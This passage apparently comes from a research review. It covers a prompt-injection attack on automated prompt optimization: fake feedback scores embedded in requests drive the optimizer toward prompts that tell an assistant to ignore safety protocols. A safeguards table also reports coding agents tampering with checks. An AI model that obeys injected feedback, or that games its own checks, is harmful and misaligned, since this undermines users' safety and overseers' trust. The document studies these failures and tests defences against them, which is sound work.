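The researchers started with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and had an optimizer called TextGrad revise it over 50 steps, with instructions to make the assistant more helpful. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. All the training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. After each step, the researchers measured how often the assistant gave a harmful response to 300 other HarmBench requests. At the start it did so 7% to 8% of the time.

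| Feedback to the optimizer | Highest rate of harmful responses | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine helpfulness scores | 5% | −0.02 |
| Genuine correctness scores | 27% | 0.18 |
| Harmfulness scores in place of helpfulness scores | 54% | 0.48 |
| Genuine helpfulness scores, with fake scores inside the requests | 30% | 0.23 |
| The same attack with 10% of the data poisoned | 18% | 0.10 |
| The full attack, with the proposed defence | 15% | 0.07 |

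The rises are rounded and don't always match the other figures exactly. Taking the highest rate over 50 steps could exaggerate the damage, since some steps will look bad by chance. But with genuine helpfulness scores, even the highest rate was below the starting rate, so the bias is probably small.

When the scores were genuine helpfulness scores, the harmful requests did no damage by themselves, and the optimizer made the prompt more cautious in response. The second row is more worrying for norm searches because nobody had tampered with those scores. They measured correctness and apparently gave little weight to safety, which was enough to make the assistant more dangerous. The Stability Score similarly leaves out honesty.

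In the third row, the attacker controls the scores. The optimizer was set to increase helpfulness, but the scores led it to produce a prompt that told the assistant to ignore its safety protocols. A second optimizer that works quite differently was nearly as vulnerable, with a rise of 0.45.

An attacker can create the fake scores in the next rows without access to the real ones, by adding text that looks like system feedback to a request. Requests likely to produce a harmful answer get a fake score of 10, and the others get 0. The optimizer treats these scores as real and rewrites the prompt to raise them. When Zhao and colleagues combined this attack with correctness scores, the rise was 0.48, as large as when they replaced the scores outright.

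Their defence highlights the part of the input that comes from the user, so that the optimizer can tell a score written there from a real one. This simple change reduced the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 without making the assistant less helpful, which is a good result. But in the main results, the researchers report the defence only against fake scores combined with helpfulness feedback, where the attack was weaker. The defence also can't help when the attacker has changed the real scores, since those arrive in the right place and look normal. For that case, the researchers suggest comparing several independent measures and investigating any disagreement, but they haven't tested this.

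A norm search could be open to the same attack. In some of the arms-race experiments, the model that rewrote a faction's constitution could read both factions' action logs. An opposing agent could send a message that looked like an official score and praised a rule that hurt that faction. Nobody has reported this happening. Marking agents' messages as untrusted text would be sensible before anyone runs such a search with outsiders.

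Reading the resulting prompts would help here too, because the poisoned ones contained phrases about serving users "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations", which few reviewers would miss. But a company that updates its prompts automatically from customer data may not have anyone reviewing them.

### The safeguards side by side

The table adds five safeguards tested in the earlier experiments: hidden checks, more seeds, changed incentives, evolved attackers and amendment by the agents.

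| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise between trials | Reliance on details that the simulator gets wrong | Jakobi's controllers succeeded in 60 of 60 and 195 of 200 real trials | Covers only the details someone thought to vary, and doesn't correct the score |
| Real trials | Differences between the simulator and actual use | About ten trials were enough for two kinds of robot | No published trial of an evolved constitution; short trials miss slow adaptation |
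| Hidden checks | Rules or programs fitted to the visible test | Coding agents tampered less often when they couldn't see the checking functions | One agent still removed the markers that the check needed |
| More seeds | Lucky scores | In one arms-race search, the attackers' drift disappeared with five games per candidate instead of two | A bug or a bad score is the same in every run |
| Changed incentives | Brittle rules | Exposed the "contribute 10" rule when the multiplier fell to 0.75 | Tests only the changes someone chooses, and the score may hide the damage |
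| Evolved attackers | Rules that work only if everyone follows them | Purely destructive attackers quickly cut the score of the original constitution's followers | A weak search misses attacks that 20 lines of code can carry out |
| Human reading | Exploits and deception stated in the text | Most prompts that hacked often said so, according to a monitor that knew the hack | Misses habits the model already has, side effects of innocent wording, and conditions that may change |
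| Amendment by the agents | Rules that no longer suit the setting | At a multiplier of 0.75, groups that wrote their own rules ended up richer than groups with fixed evolved rules | They still did worse than if nobody had contributed, and no test included members who wanted to corrupt the rules |
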